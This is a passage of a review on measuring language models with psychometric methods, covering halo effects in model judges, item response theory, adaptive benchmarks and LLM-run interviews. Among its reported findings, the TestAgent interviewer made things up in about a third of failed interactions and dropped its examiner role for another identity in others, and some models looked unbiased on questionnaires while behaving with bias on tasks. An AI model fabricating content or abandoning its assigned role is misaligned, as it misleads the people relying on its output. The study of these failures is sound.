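The authors also tested how well a single factor accounted for the six marks in each dimension. Six items have 15 correlations between them, and the model must reproduce these from six loadings. This leaves nine *degrees of freedom*, or nine ways the model could fail to fit. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. A perfect fit gives 1, and the authors accepted 0.90 or higher. Eight dimensions reached this, but Content Quality didn't. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower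 is better. The authors had set a limit of 0.08, and no dimension met it.

They argue in defence that RMSEA can mislead in models with few degrees of freedom. That is a problem in small samples, where chance alone can raise the index, but these samples were large. With nine degrees of freedom and the 2,193 answers used for version 4.5, a perfectly fitting model would have an RMSEA above 0.025 in only about one sample in a hundred, by the standard formula. The values for that version ranged from 0.106 to 0.228. Marks bunched at the top of a five-point scale may have inflated them somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

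The pass rate also seems to depend on the batch. In version 4.5, three items fell below 0.40 and Cognitive Load failed the CFI test. Versions 4.6 and 4.7 changed only the sixth Hallucination Control item, but by version 4.7 the other two items and Cognitive Load had passed.

Some of the agreement probably comes from asking nearly the same question twice. In version 4.5, the item on signalling uncertainty and the item on qualifying claims had loadings of 0.958 and 0.954, which implies a correlation of about 0.91. That is above the study's planned cutoff of 0.85 for treating a pair as redundant.

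They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between items. In the set of 594 answers, the average mark across all dimensions rose from 4.12 on simple scenarios to 4.30 on moderate ones and 4.48 on complex ones. They take this as a sign that the scale responds to task complexity. But complex scenarios are also longer. Doleh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between complexity and text length even within the same difficulty tier. Longer scenarios may well lead to longer answers, and a scorer that gives longer answers higher marks would produce the same rise. It's also slightly odd that scores for handling difficulty go up when the task gets harder.

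### Six marks from one impression

Suppose DeepSeek forms one overall impression of an answer, perhaps that it is fluent and confident, and that this accounts for 40% of the variation in each of the six marks. The rest is unrelated noise. Any two marks then correlate at 0.4, and alpha is

(6 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.80

Six marks that reflected only a single impression and noise would pass the test even if none of them had anything to do with the dimension. Factor analysis wouldn't expose the problem, because the shared impression would appear as a single factor. Each item would have a loading of √0.4, or about 0.63. Apart from sampling error, the CFI would be 1 and the RMSEA 0, which are better results than MAAC's.

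Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, which Edward Thorndike described in human raters in 1920. Ordinary questionnaires are less exposed to one rater's halo effect because each person fills in their own form. In MAAC, one model gives all six marks for a dimension in response to one scoring prompt, so it can also make later marks consistent with earlier ones.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, had four language models rate statements from a shopping questionnaire, such as "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable." Changing the random seed hardly changed the models' answers, so the researchers began each of 500 runs per model with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions one by one, with its earlier answers in its context. GPT-4o's alpha for the usefulness of recommendations was 0.96, compared with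 0.83 for 248 human shoppers. Li and colleagues see this as support for the validity of such tests. A simpler explanation is that the model, which had no shopping experience to report, kept its answers consistent with the random first answer.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found direct evidence of halo in model scorers too. Twelve models each gave five sub-scores to 977 Brazilian student essays, and the sub-scores still correlated at 0.26 on average after a statistical model adjusted for essay quality and scorer strictness. In a follow-up with six cheaper models, requesting each sub-score in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid halo. Human raters show halo too. When Sunkavalli compared models with two trained human raters on the same essays,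 no model showed more halo than the worse of the two humans.

This doesn't prove that halo explains MAAC's alphas, and some results count against the simplest version of that explanation. DeepSeek was also the scorer when Cognitive Load had an alpha of −0.152, so using DeepSeek isn't enough on its own to make six marks agree. Scenario difficulty also accounted for 41% of the variation in Knowledge Transfer and almost none in Process-Outcome Alignment, which a single impression shared equally by all nine dimensions wouldn't produce. But there could be a separate impression for each dimension, and rewriting the items may have made them easier to answer from that impression.

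One obvious check is whether the nine dimensions are distinct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that model scorers often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Doleh and Chinnam warned that one general factor might dominate the nine dimensions. They predicted seven correlations between pairs of dimensions and said that any pair correlated above 0.85 would be measuring the same thing. The validation study analyses each dimension separately and doesn't report the correlations between them. Even a clear general factor would need interpreting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed benchmark results and found that the dominant factor seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size.

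The study also reports no human marks for the same answers and no second scorer. In an earlier test, five models agreed almost perfectly when rating the complexity of scenarios, but Doleh and Chinnam caution that the cognitive dimensions are harder to judge and may produce less agreement. A second scorer would help to separate DeepSeek's scoring tendencies from properties of the answers, though two models can share a bias. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a scorer with a higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate, because errors that cluster together can raise alpha. It recommends testing a scorer against known correct marks or with varied wordings of its instructions.

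Researchers can also edit an answer and check whether the right mark changes, which comes closer to testing validity as the causal account defines it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) did this with seven model scorers. Some edits changed only the style of a text, and others changed its meaning in one small respect. Human annotators decided which way the verdict should go. The scorers reached 0.945 for consistency but only 0.319 for responding to the changes in meaning. They usually noticed when a claim had become broader but largely missed it when a claim had become more committed. That is worrying for a scale like Hallucination Control, which depends on the scorer noticing the second kind of change.

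Doleh and colleagues note that their data are marked answers, not a large sample of different AI systems, and that the results validate the instrument only "under an AI adjudication regime". They list the missing comparison with tools and the poor fit of Content Quality as limitations. They also note that they used fresh answers in every round instead of one fixed set, and that they hadn't predicted the five kinds of failure. Still, they call the scale "ready for baseline empirical use with documented caveats". The evidence supports the narrower claim that DeepSeek can fill in the form without format errors and that most of its marks within a dimension agree. It doesn't yet support the claim that a system with a high score handles cognitive load well.

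### Questionnaires checked against behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with how the models behaved outside the questionnaires. They left out alpha and factor analysis because both need a sample of individuals who differ from one another, and it isn't clear what such a sample would be for language models.

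Instead they changed the questionnaires and counted how many answers stayed the same. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 144 people. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. Correlations between the tests looked similar to those in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). If the researchers had stopped there, they could have reported moderate reliability and some evidence of validity.

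They then gave the models three practical tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in race. The researchers compared the neighbourhoods on figures such as income, unemployment and poverty.
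- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported. Its judgements matched human labels 88% of the time in a sample of 100.

The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour on these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored lower on prejudice tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models in this comparison. (Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, didn't follow the task instructions well enough to be included.) Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

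The behavioural measures also have weaknesses. Each attribute had only one task, and with 16 models the correlations are imprecise. The list of stereotypically female words for the letters includes "her", which is common in any letter about a woman, so the sexism score partly counts pronouns. In the housing test, which doesn't have this problem, the gap in neighbourhood quality between white and Black users grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest.

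## Choosing the next item from a calibrated bank

An adaptive test skips items that are far too easy or too hard for the examinee, because the tester would learn little from the answers. In *Position*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) name the GRE, the TOEFL and Duolingo among the exams for people that use this method, and argue that AI developers should adopt it too. One reason they give is that running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 hours of GPU time, or about $10,000 in access fees.

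In most of the tests below, a formula chooses the items and the language model is only the examinee.

### From answers to an ability estimate

In the two-parameter version of item response theory, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the examinee's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. If b is 0 and a is 1.5, an examinee with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance and one with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance. If a is only 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

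The scale has no natural zero or unit. Testers usually set the average ability in the calibration sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a score of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above that sample's average. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version accounts for guessing by adding a minimum probability of a correct answer, perhaps about 25% for a question with four options.

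Calibration starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each examinee in the calibration sample and a column for each item. Software searches for the examinee abilities and the item difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table. After that, the item values stay fixed, so a new examinee's ability is the only unknown.

Before the first answer, the tester typically assumes that this ability comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, called the *prior*. After each answer, the most probable ability is the θ for which

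sum of a × (u − p) = θ

over all the items so far, where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side adds up how much better the examinee did than expected, with more weight on the more discriminating items. The θ on the right comes from the prior, which pulls the estimate towards zero. (Some tests use the mean of the probable abilities instead of the most probable one, which gives slightly different numbers.)

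To choose the next item, the program works out each unused item's *Fisher information*, which measures how much an answer would sharpen the estimate:

I = a²p(1 − p)

An item gives the most information when the examinee has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and close to none when the result is almost certain. As *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes, the information from separate items adds up. The prior adds 1 to this total, and the *standard error* of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

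The test stops when the standard error falls below a chosen limit or when the test reaches a maximum length. A limit of 0.316 corresponds to a reliability of 0.90 and requires total information of 10. The prior supplies 1, so the items have to supply 9. An item with a discrimination of 1 supplies 0.25 when its difficulty exactly matches the test-taker's ability, so the test needs 36 such items. With a discrimination of 2, each item supplies 1 and the test needs only nine.

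### One step with four items

Suppose the bank has four items and the examinee's estimated ability is 0. The table shows each item's information at that estimate, and at the updated estimate after a right or wrong answer to item 2.

| Item | a | b | At the start (θ = 0) | After a right answer (θ = 0.49) | After a wrong answer (θ = −0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.197 | 0.150 | 0.234 |
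| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.563 | used | used |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.256 | 0.328 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.027 |

Item 2 has the most information at the start, so the program presents it first. Item 4 discriminates better but is far too hard. An examinee at 0 has a 2% chance of getting it right, and the almost certain wrong answer would add very little information.

If the answer to item 2 is right, the new estimate is the solution of θ = 1.5 × (1 − p), about 0.49. The standard error falls from 1 to 0.82, and item 3 comes next. If the answer is wrong, the estimate is about −0.49 and the easy item 1 comes next.

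Suppose the answer was right but the scorer marked it wrong. The estimate is then almost one standard deviation too low, and the program asks item 1 instead of item 3. For an examinee whose answers support an ability of 0.49, item 1 gives less than half as much information as item 3. If the examinee also gets item 1 right, the estimate rises only to −0.27. With correct marking and a right answer to item 3, it would have been 0.93.

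Later items would reduce the effect of the mistake, although some of the tests below stop after 30 or 40 items. If someone notices the mistake afterwards, the tester can recalculate the estimate, but the examinee will already have answered questions chosen for somebody weaker.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Developers test a model repeatedly while they train it, to see whether it is still improving. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive test for this purpose. They calibrated the items on 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for every item of six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training, using Fisher information to select the items. To keep the test fair, they excluded these six models and their close relatives from the calibration sample.

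They judged the scores mainly by *rank distance* and *variation*. Rank distance is how many places a model's rank on one benchmark differs from its rank on another that tests a similar ability. Variation is the score's total movement between successive checkpoints, divided by its net change over all of training. A model that improved steadily would have a variation of about 1, so a variation of 19 means the curve mostly zigzagged.

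Fluid Benchmarking differs from a random sample of items in two respects: it replaces the percentage correct with an IRT ability estimate, and it selects the items adaptively. Hofmann and colleagues separated the two by also calculating ability estimates from random items. With 50 items per benchmark, they found:

| Method | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
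| Random items, ability estimate | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 8.8 | 6.5 |

The ability estimate produced 4.1 places of the 6.4-place drop in rank distance, and adaptive selection produced 9.2 points of the 12.6-point drop in variation. With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly affected rank distance (8.3, compared with 8.4 for random selection) but still cut variation from 10.9 to 4.9. A tester who can run 500 items and only wants a ranking could therefore choose them at random, but a developer watching a training curve would still benefit from adaptive selection.

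Earlier methods used IRT to choose a fixed subset of items, and some of these subsets made training curves less steady. One 100-item subset had a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this happened because the model was given the same items at every stage of training. In one run, reaching a given precision took about 20 items at the start of training and over 80 midway.

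Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random 100-item sample of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, contained 0.75 of them on average, while an adaptively chosen sample contained 0.01. When a question's answer key is wrong, strong models don't do much better on it than weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the program rarely picks it.

The evidence on rank distance comes from only two pairs of benchmarks. It supports the claim that the scores predict results on a similar test, but doesn't show what ability the two tests share.

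### How much adaptive selection saves

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated five general benchmarks on more than 3,000 models from the same leaderboard. Its system, ATLAS, stops testing a model when the standard error reaches a limit, after at least 30 items and at most 500. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, it needed 41 items on average from a bank of 5,600.

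In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the medical knowledge of 38 language models. Their bank held 2,815 secret multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam, calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. Each model answered the whole bank and also took an adaptive test, which used 37 items on average and took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.988.

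*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, where ability means a tendency to respond safely. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested a company's data-analysis agent, a language model that uses tools to answer questions about data. She and Lin calibrated the agent's 519-question benchmark on 287 runs and tried several shortened versions on the next 287.

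| Test | Items asked | Measure | Adaptive items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 of 5,600 | Average error in ability | 0.157 | 0.240, with 100 items |
| Medical exam | 37 of 2,815 | Root mean square error in ability | 0.150 | 0.174 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (safety) | 6 of 5,694 | Rank correlation with full test | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 78 of 1,273 | Rank correlation with full test | 0.90 | 0.86 |
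| HarmBench (safety) | 17 of 400 | Rank correlation with full test | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (safety) | 3,000 of 11,435 | Rank correlation with full test | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Data-analysis agent | 200 of 519 | Error in percentage points | 1.03 | 1.79 |

(The random figure for the medical exam is flattering, because it uses the average of 100 random tests for each model.)

The reported reductions in test length, often above 95%, come mostly from accepting a less precise score. In a simulation of the medical test, adaptive selection needed 58 items to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random selection needed 89. Random selection would therefore have used 96.8% fewer items than the full bank, and adaptive selection 97.9% fewer. Adaptive selection still usefully shortened the test by about a third compared with random selection. On AIR-Bench, random selection had almost caught up by 38 items,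 with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.94 for adaptive selection.

The medical adaptive test ranked the 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which looks too good. Zheng and colleagues attribute the match to clear gaps between groups of models. But six of the models had full-bank abilities between 0.93 and 0.99, and a test with a standard error of about 0.3 should have changed their order.

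Adaptive selection failed most clearly on SafetyBench, where random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items and the adaptive test hadn't reached it with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to help most where items differ widely in discrimination, and SafetyBench has one of the widest spreads of the six benchmarks. The small calibration sample may have contributed. They had results from only 29 models and set aside ten for testing, leaving 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items. But WMDP had equally few models, and adaptive selection did slightly better than random there. Comparing the results with the average score on the full benchmark may also have favored random selection. A large random sample approximates that average well, while an adaptive test keeps choosing the most discriminating items, which may not be typical.

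A fixed subset is often good enough. She and Lin sorted their questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one from each. With 100 questions, the estimated pass rate was off by 2.65 percentage points on average. An adaptive test that treated ability as a single quantity was off by 2.92, and one that allowed for several abilities was off by 1.97. The test that allowed for several abilities was the most accurate at every length, but the team adopted the fixed subset because it was simpler to run. The fixed subset also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration.

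An adaptive test also has to save more work than its calibration takes. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ranked groups of four models using 2% of the items in five benchmarks. On average, they misordered fewer than one of the six pairs in each group. They needed so few items because they stopped testing once they could clearly tell neighbouring models apart, without waiting for a precise score for each one. But every calibration model had to answer every item, and the savings didn't make up for that work until about 70 models had taken the test.

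### Items for every level of ability

An adaptive test needs suitable items for every examinee. In the medical bank, difficulties range from −1.11 to 1.44 and most are close to zero, which suits medical students. The best language models scored above 2, where an average item gives only about a third as much information as it does at zero. OpenAI's o1 therefore needed 73 items, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an ability of 0.25, needed 23.

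The problem gets worse when new models are stronger than those in the calibration sample. IRT can't determine how hard an item is if no model in the sample answered it correctly, so all such items get roughly the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would quickly reach these items, and the test couldn't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

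According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), a test is obsolete when most models score above 90%, but if only the top two or three score around 95%, it can still separate the other models. The paper's benchmark includes proof tasks that none of the tested models solved. These tasks could help measure better models, but nobody can calibrate them until some models solve them.

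When a test has become too easy, IRT can still give high-scoring models a wide range of ability estimates, but the distances between the top models are much less certain than that range suggests. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 for safety, and Spagliardi and colleagues report that their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means one unsafe response, so the distance between the safest models depends on only a few responses.

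### Item properties that hold for new examinees

An item's IRT difficulty is independent of who takes the test only under certain conditions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists them: the test must measure the assumed number of abilities, answers must be independent given ability, each item must fit the IRT model, and the items must behave the same way in different groups of examinees. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their own item values describe the models they tested and aren't intrinsic to the items.

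The calibration samples for language models are also less varied than their size suggests. Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few base models, so a sample of 3,000 models contains far fewer than 3,000 independent examinees. Balkır and colleagues had 84 sets of answers to each item, but these came from 21 models, each run at four temperature settings. The 287 calibration runs in She and Lin all came from successive versions of one agent. That is reasonable for tracking that agent but would be a narrow basis for comparing different agents.

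Item parameters estimated from small samples are uncertain, but the usual information formula treats them as exact. A program that picks the most informative item from thousands will therefore tend to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which had answers from 12 models to 29,309 items, proposes averaging each item's information over a range of plausible difficulties.

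Errors in the item values also make the reported standard error too small. ATLAS aimed for a standard error of 0.1 on HellaSwag, which should have meant an average error of about 0.08, but the average error was 0.157. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, it was 0.064, so the problem doesn't affect every bank equally.

Li and colleagues used the science benchmark ARC to check whether their item values would hold for unfamiliar models. When they left all 321 Mixtral-family models out of the calibration, the average error in ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error rose to 0.126. These results are encouraging for a new family from the same period, but less so for a new generation, which may differ much more from the calibration sample than these later models did.

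Translation is a harder test of whether a calibration carries over. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used just over 100 models to calibrate translated versions of two benchmarks separately in each language. They scored agreement between languages on a scale where 1 means the items come in the same order in every language and values near 0 mean chance agreement. For school mathematics problems in eleven languages, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. When they split the models into two halves, the halves agreed strongly within each language, so the differences between languages aren't just noise.

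Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, so adaptive selection relies most heavily on the parameter that transfers worst. Dhar and colleagues also tested this on a multilingual version of MMLU, choosing half of the items in one language and using them to rank models in another. For models outside the calibration sample, the correlation with the full test in the second language was 0.88 when they chose items by difficulty alone and 0.78 when they also used discrimination. On the mathematics problems, the selection method made almost no difference, and random items did about as well.

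Even difficulty varied by language for many items. After adjusting for some languages being harder for models overall, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. Swahili had the highest proportion on MMLU, at 69%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more consistent. Until someone tests larger models, a bank calibrated in English needs to be recalibrated for each other language.

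### Answers that are independent given ability

The formulas assume that, once the examinee's ability is known, a right answer to one item doesn't change the chance of a right answer to another. Psychometricians call this *local independence*. If the bank in the worked example contained a near-copy of item 2, the program would count the copy's information in full, although the second answer would add almost nothing new. The standard error would be too small and the test would stop too early.

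Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found a violation in the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On one task of 250 yes-or-no puzzles, a model called BgGPT correctly answered all 122 puzzles whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Both got about half the puzzles right, but a short test that happened to contain mostly "yes" puzzles would give BgGPT a very high score and Hebrew-Gemma a very low one.

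In the usual IRT model, the more able examinee has the better chance on every item, so a single ability can't represent a language model's tendency to do better or worse depending on which answer is correct. Luo and colleagues added a term for this tendency, with a separate value for each language model. Versions of Phi and DeepSeek had totals only 14 answers apart, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Some of that disagreement would occur by chance even between equally able models. However, removing the estimated effect of the correct answer moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

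The corrected ranking isn't clearly better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, by the letter the model favoured or by the full text of the option. Correcting the letter-based scores for this kind of effect lowered their correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. Switching from text to letters with the same prompt also made the answer key matter more. The item values therefore depend on the scoring method, and a bank calibrated with one method may not work with the other.

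Shared context can break independence too. If a model answers all the items in one conversation, it can copy the format of an earlier answer, repeat an earlier mistake or learn something from one question that helps with the next. In an adaptive test, each examinee gets a different sequence, so these effects differ between examinees. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by presenting each medical question independently. They found almost no dependence between items in the students' answers, but the language models' answers could still show a pattern like BgGPT's.

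### Scoring that keeps up with the test

An adaptive test needs a mark for each answer before it can choose the next item. This is easy with multiple-choice questions and a correct key. Human raters would usually be too slow for open answers, so the tester needs an automatic scorer. A fixed subset avoids this problem because the examinee can answer all the items at once and people can mark them later.

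Balkır and colleagues adapted the method to scores between 0 and 1, including those from a model judge. The expected score, μ, follows the same curve as the chance of a right answer, and an item's information becomes μ(1 − μ) ÷ k. Here k measures how noisy the scores are, and the researchers estimate it separately for each combination of benchmark and scoring method. Doubling k halves each item's information, so reaching the same precision takes about twice as many items.

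This protects the test against random errors by the scorer but not against a consistent bias. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, as some scorers of creative ideas seem to, verbose models get higher estimated abilities. The items where length affects scores most then appear to separate strong models from weak ones very well, so the program will select them more often. Fluid Benchmarking showed that adaptive selection avoids items with random errors in the key. However, adaptive selection could make a consistent bias worse.

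### Keeping the items from leaking

Exam boards limit how often each item appears, because people remember questions and pass them on. A program that always chooses the most informative item uses the same few repeatedly. If every examinee starts with an estimate of 0, everyone gets the same first question. After the first question, ATLAS chooses at random from the five most informative items. On average, no more than 12% of examinees saw any one item, and two tests shared 11% to 23% of their items.

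For language models, the larger risk is that items leak into the training data, because a leaked item's calibrated difficulty no longer applies. In a 37-item test, a few leaked items can raise the estimate considerably and make the program select harder items than it should. If only some of the harder items have leaked, the pattern of answers may look odd enough to reveal the leak, but if most of them have, the answers look like those of an able model.

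Keeping the bank secret helps, but a tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send the questions to that company. Zheng and colleagues sent all 2,815 medical questions to several companies' models to check the adaptive test against the full bank. In routine use, the adaptive test would expose only about 37 questions at a time. Replacing exposed questions requires calibrating new ones on a fresh sample, and a question written during the test has no calibrated difficulty.

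## Letting a model write the next question

A language model can read an examinee's last answer and write a new question in response. Nobody can leak such a question in advance, and it can follow up on a vague or surprising answer. But the question's difficulty is unknown, and IRT requires it to turn an answer into an ability estimate. When only one examinee sees a question, a right answer could mean that the examinee is able or that the question was easy.

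Two examinees may also have no questions in common, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. If the model gives stronger examinees harder questions, as intended, a strong and a weak examinee could both get six out of ten.

The model's interpretation of earlier answers also shapes the test. In the tests with a question bank, only the mark affected the next question, but an interviewer model reacts to the whole answer, including its style. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer that sorts participants into four levels, from novice to expert, and matches the complexity of the next question to their level. In 246 interviews, its levels agreed well with independently reported expertise (a weighted kappa of 0.80), and it asked more complex questions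 of people it rated higher. But if it takes a terse expert for a novice, it will ask simple questions, which give the expert little chance to show the reasoning that would correct the rating.

### TestAgent: a calibrated bank in conversation

In *TestAgent*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the question bank and change only how the examinee interacts with it. A formula picks the next question, and a language model rephrases it as part of a conversation. The examinee replies freely, and the model converts the reply into one of the bank's answer categories, such as one of seven levels of agreement in a personality test. The formula then updates its estimate of the examinee and picks another question.

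Before accepting a category, the system checks that the reply is on topic, coherent and clear enough to classify. If it isn't, the model writes a similar question and tries again. The system also follows up on answers that look improbable given the current estimate, in case the examinee was guessing.

This is a sensible way to get open answers out of a calibrated test, but the calibration is weaker than it looks. The researchers fitted the question parameters to answers from GPT-4 as it simulated test-takers with different abilities and personalities. Those parameters also describe the original wording, but the examinee gets a paraphrase or a newly written substitute. The system double-checks only surprising answers, so an estimate that goes wrong early may be harder to correct.

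Yu and colleagues tested TestAgent on school mathematics, a checklist of psychiatric symptoms and the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 personality types. They estimated each examinee's ability from some answers and used the estimate to predict others. When Fisher information was used to select the mathematics questions, TestAgent raised accuracy from 64.9% to 65.3% after five questions and from 68.5% to 69.4% after twenty. These gains are small, since each method's results varied by more than a percentage point between runs.

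The better-known result is that TestAgent needs 20% fewer questions for the same precision. That simulation used the estimate from answering the whole question bank as the "true" ability. The result therefore shows that TestAgent reaches its full-length estimate sooner, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Fifty volunteers took both TestAgent and a traditional MBTI test and rated TestAgent significantly higher for fluency, interaction and speed. Their ratings of its accuracy were only impressions. Yu and colleagues also examined 50 failed interactions. The model made something up in 34% of them and dropped the examiner role for another identity in 28%.

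### A one-hour interview and 25 dilemmas

TestAgent can't show whether freely written questions are worth having, because every question starts from the bank. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested this more directly. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked everyone one core question on each of ten fixed topics, such as fears, coping with stress and value conflicts, but used new wording for each person. After reading the answers, it asked three to five follow-ups about anything unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic, quoting the person's own words where possible, and then wrote a summary.

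The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling. Seventeen were multiple-choice, seven used a rating from 1 to 5, and one used a ranking. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

After the dilemmas, 26 of the participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions. One asked them to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. For these 26, Su and colleagues could swap the adaptive follow-ups for the fixed ones and keep everything else the same.

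They also used two baselines that required no interview. In the first, GPT-5 answered the dilemmas as an ordinary person would, with no information about the participant. The second predicted that each participant would give the most common answer among the other participants. The table shows the share of answers predicted correctly, with partial credit for the ranking.

| Basis for the prediction | All 46 | The 26 with both kinds of follow-up |
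|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, nothing about the person | 0.392 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5, core questions | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| GPT-5, core and adaptive follow-ups | 0.400 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5, core and fixed follow-ups | not asked | 0.394 |
| GPT-5, interviewer's summary | 0.388 | 0.385 |
| Majority answer of the other participants | 0.407 | 0.426 |

The adaptive follow-ups were no better than the fixed ones (difference 0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.042). Adaptive follow-ups gave better predictions for 12 people, and fixed ones did for 14. Predictions based on an hour of interview were no better than guesses at what most people would say. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did worse than GPT-5 and didn't benefit from the follow-ups either.

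GPT-5 had to support its predictions with quotations. For the multiple-choice dilemmas, it quoted the fixed follow-ups in 59% of predictions and the adaptive ones in 38%. Its predictions were more accurate when it quoted an adaptive follow-up, but guessing the majority answer was also more accurate on those dilemmas, because they were easier to predict.

### Where the information was missing

Su and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-5 had overlooked information in the transcripts or the information was never there. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, along with the transcripts and the right answers. For 85% of the errors, Claude found no evidence that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. It judged that GPT-5 had missed the relevant passage in 4% of the errors, failed to combine several passages in another 4%, and drawn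 the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage in 7%. A second auditor, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, found no distinguishing evidence for about 90% of the errors.

The auditors knew which predictions were wrong, and this probably affected the result. Claude found evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones. The audit also counted a passage as no evidence if it supported the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, so the other 85% of wrong predictions include cases where the transcript was misleading as well as cases where it contained no relevant evidence.

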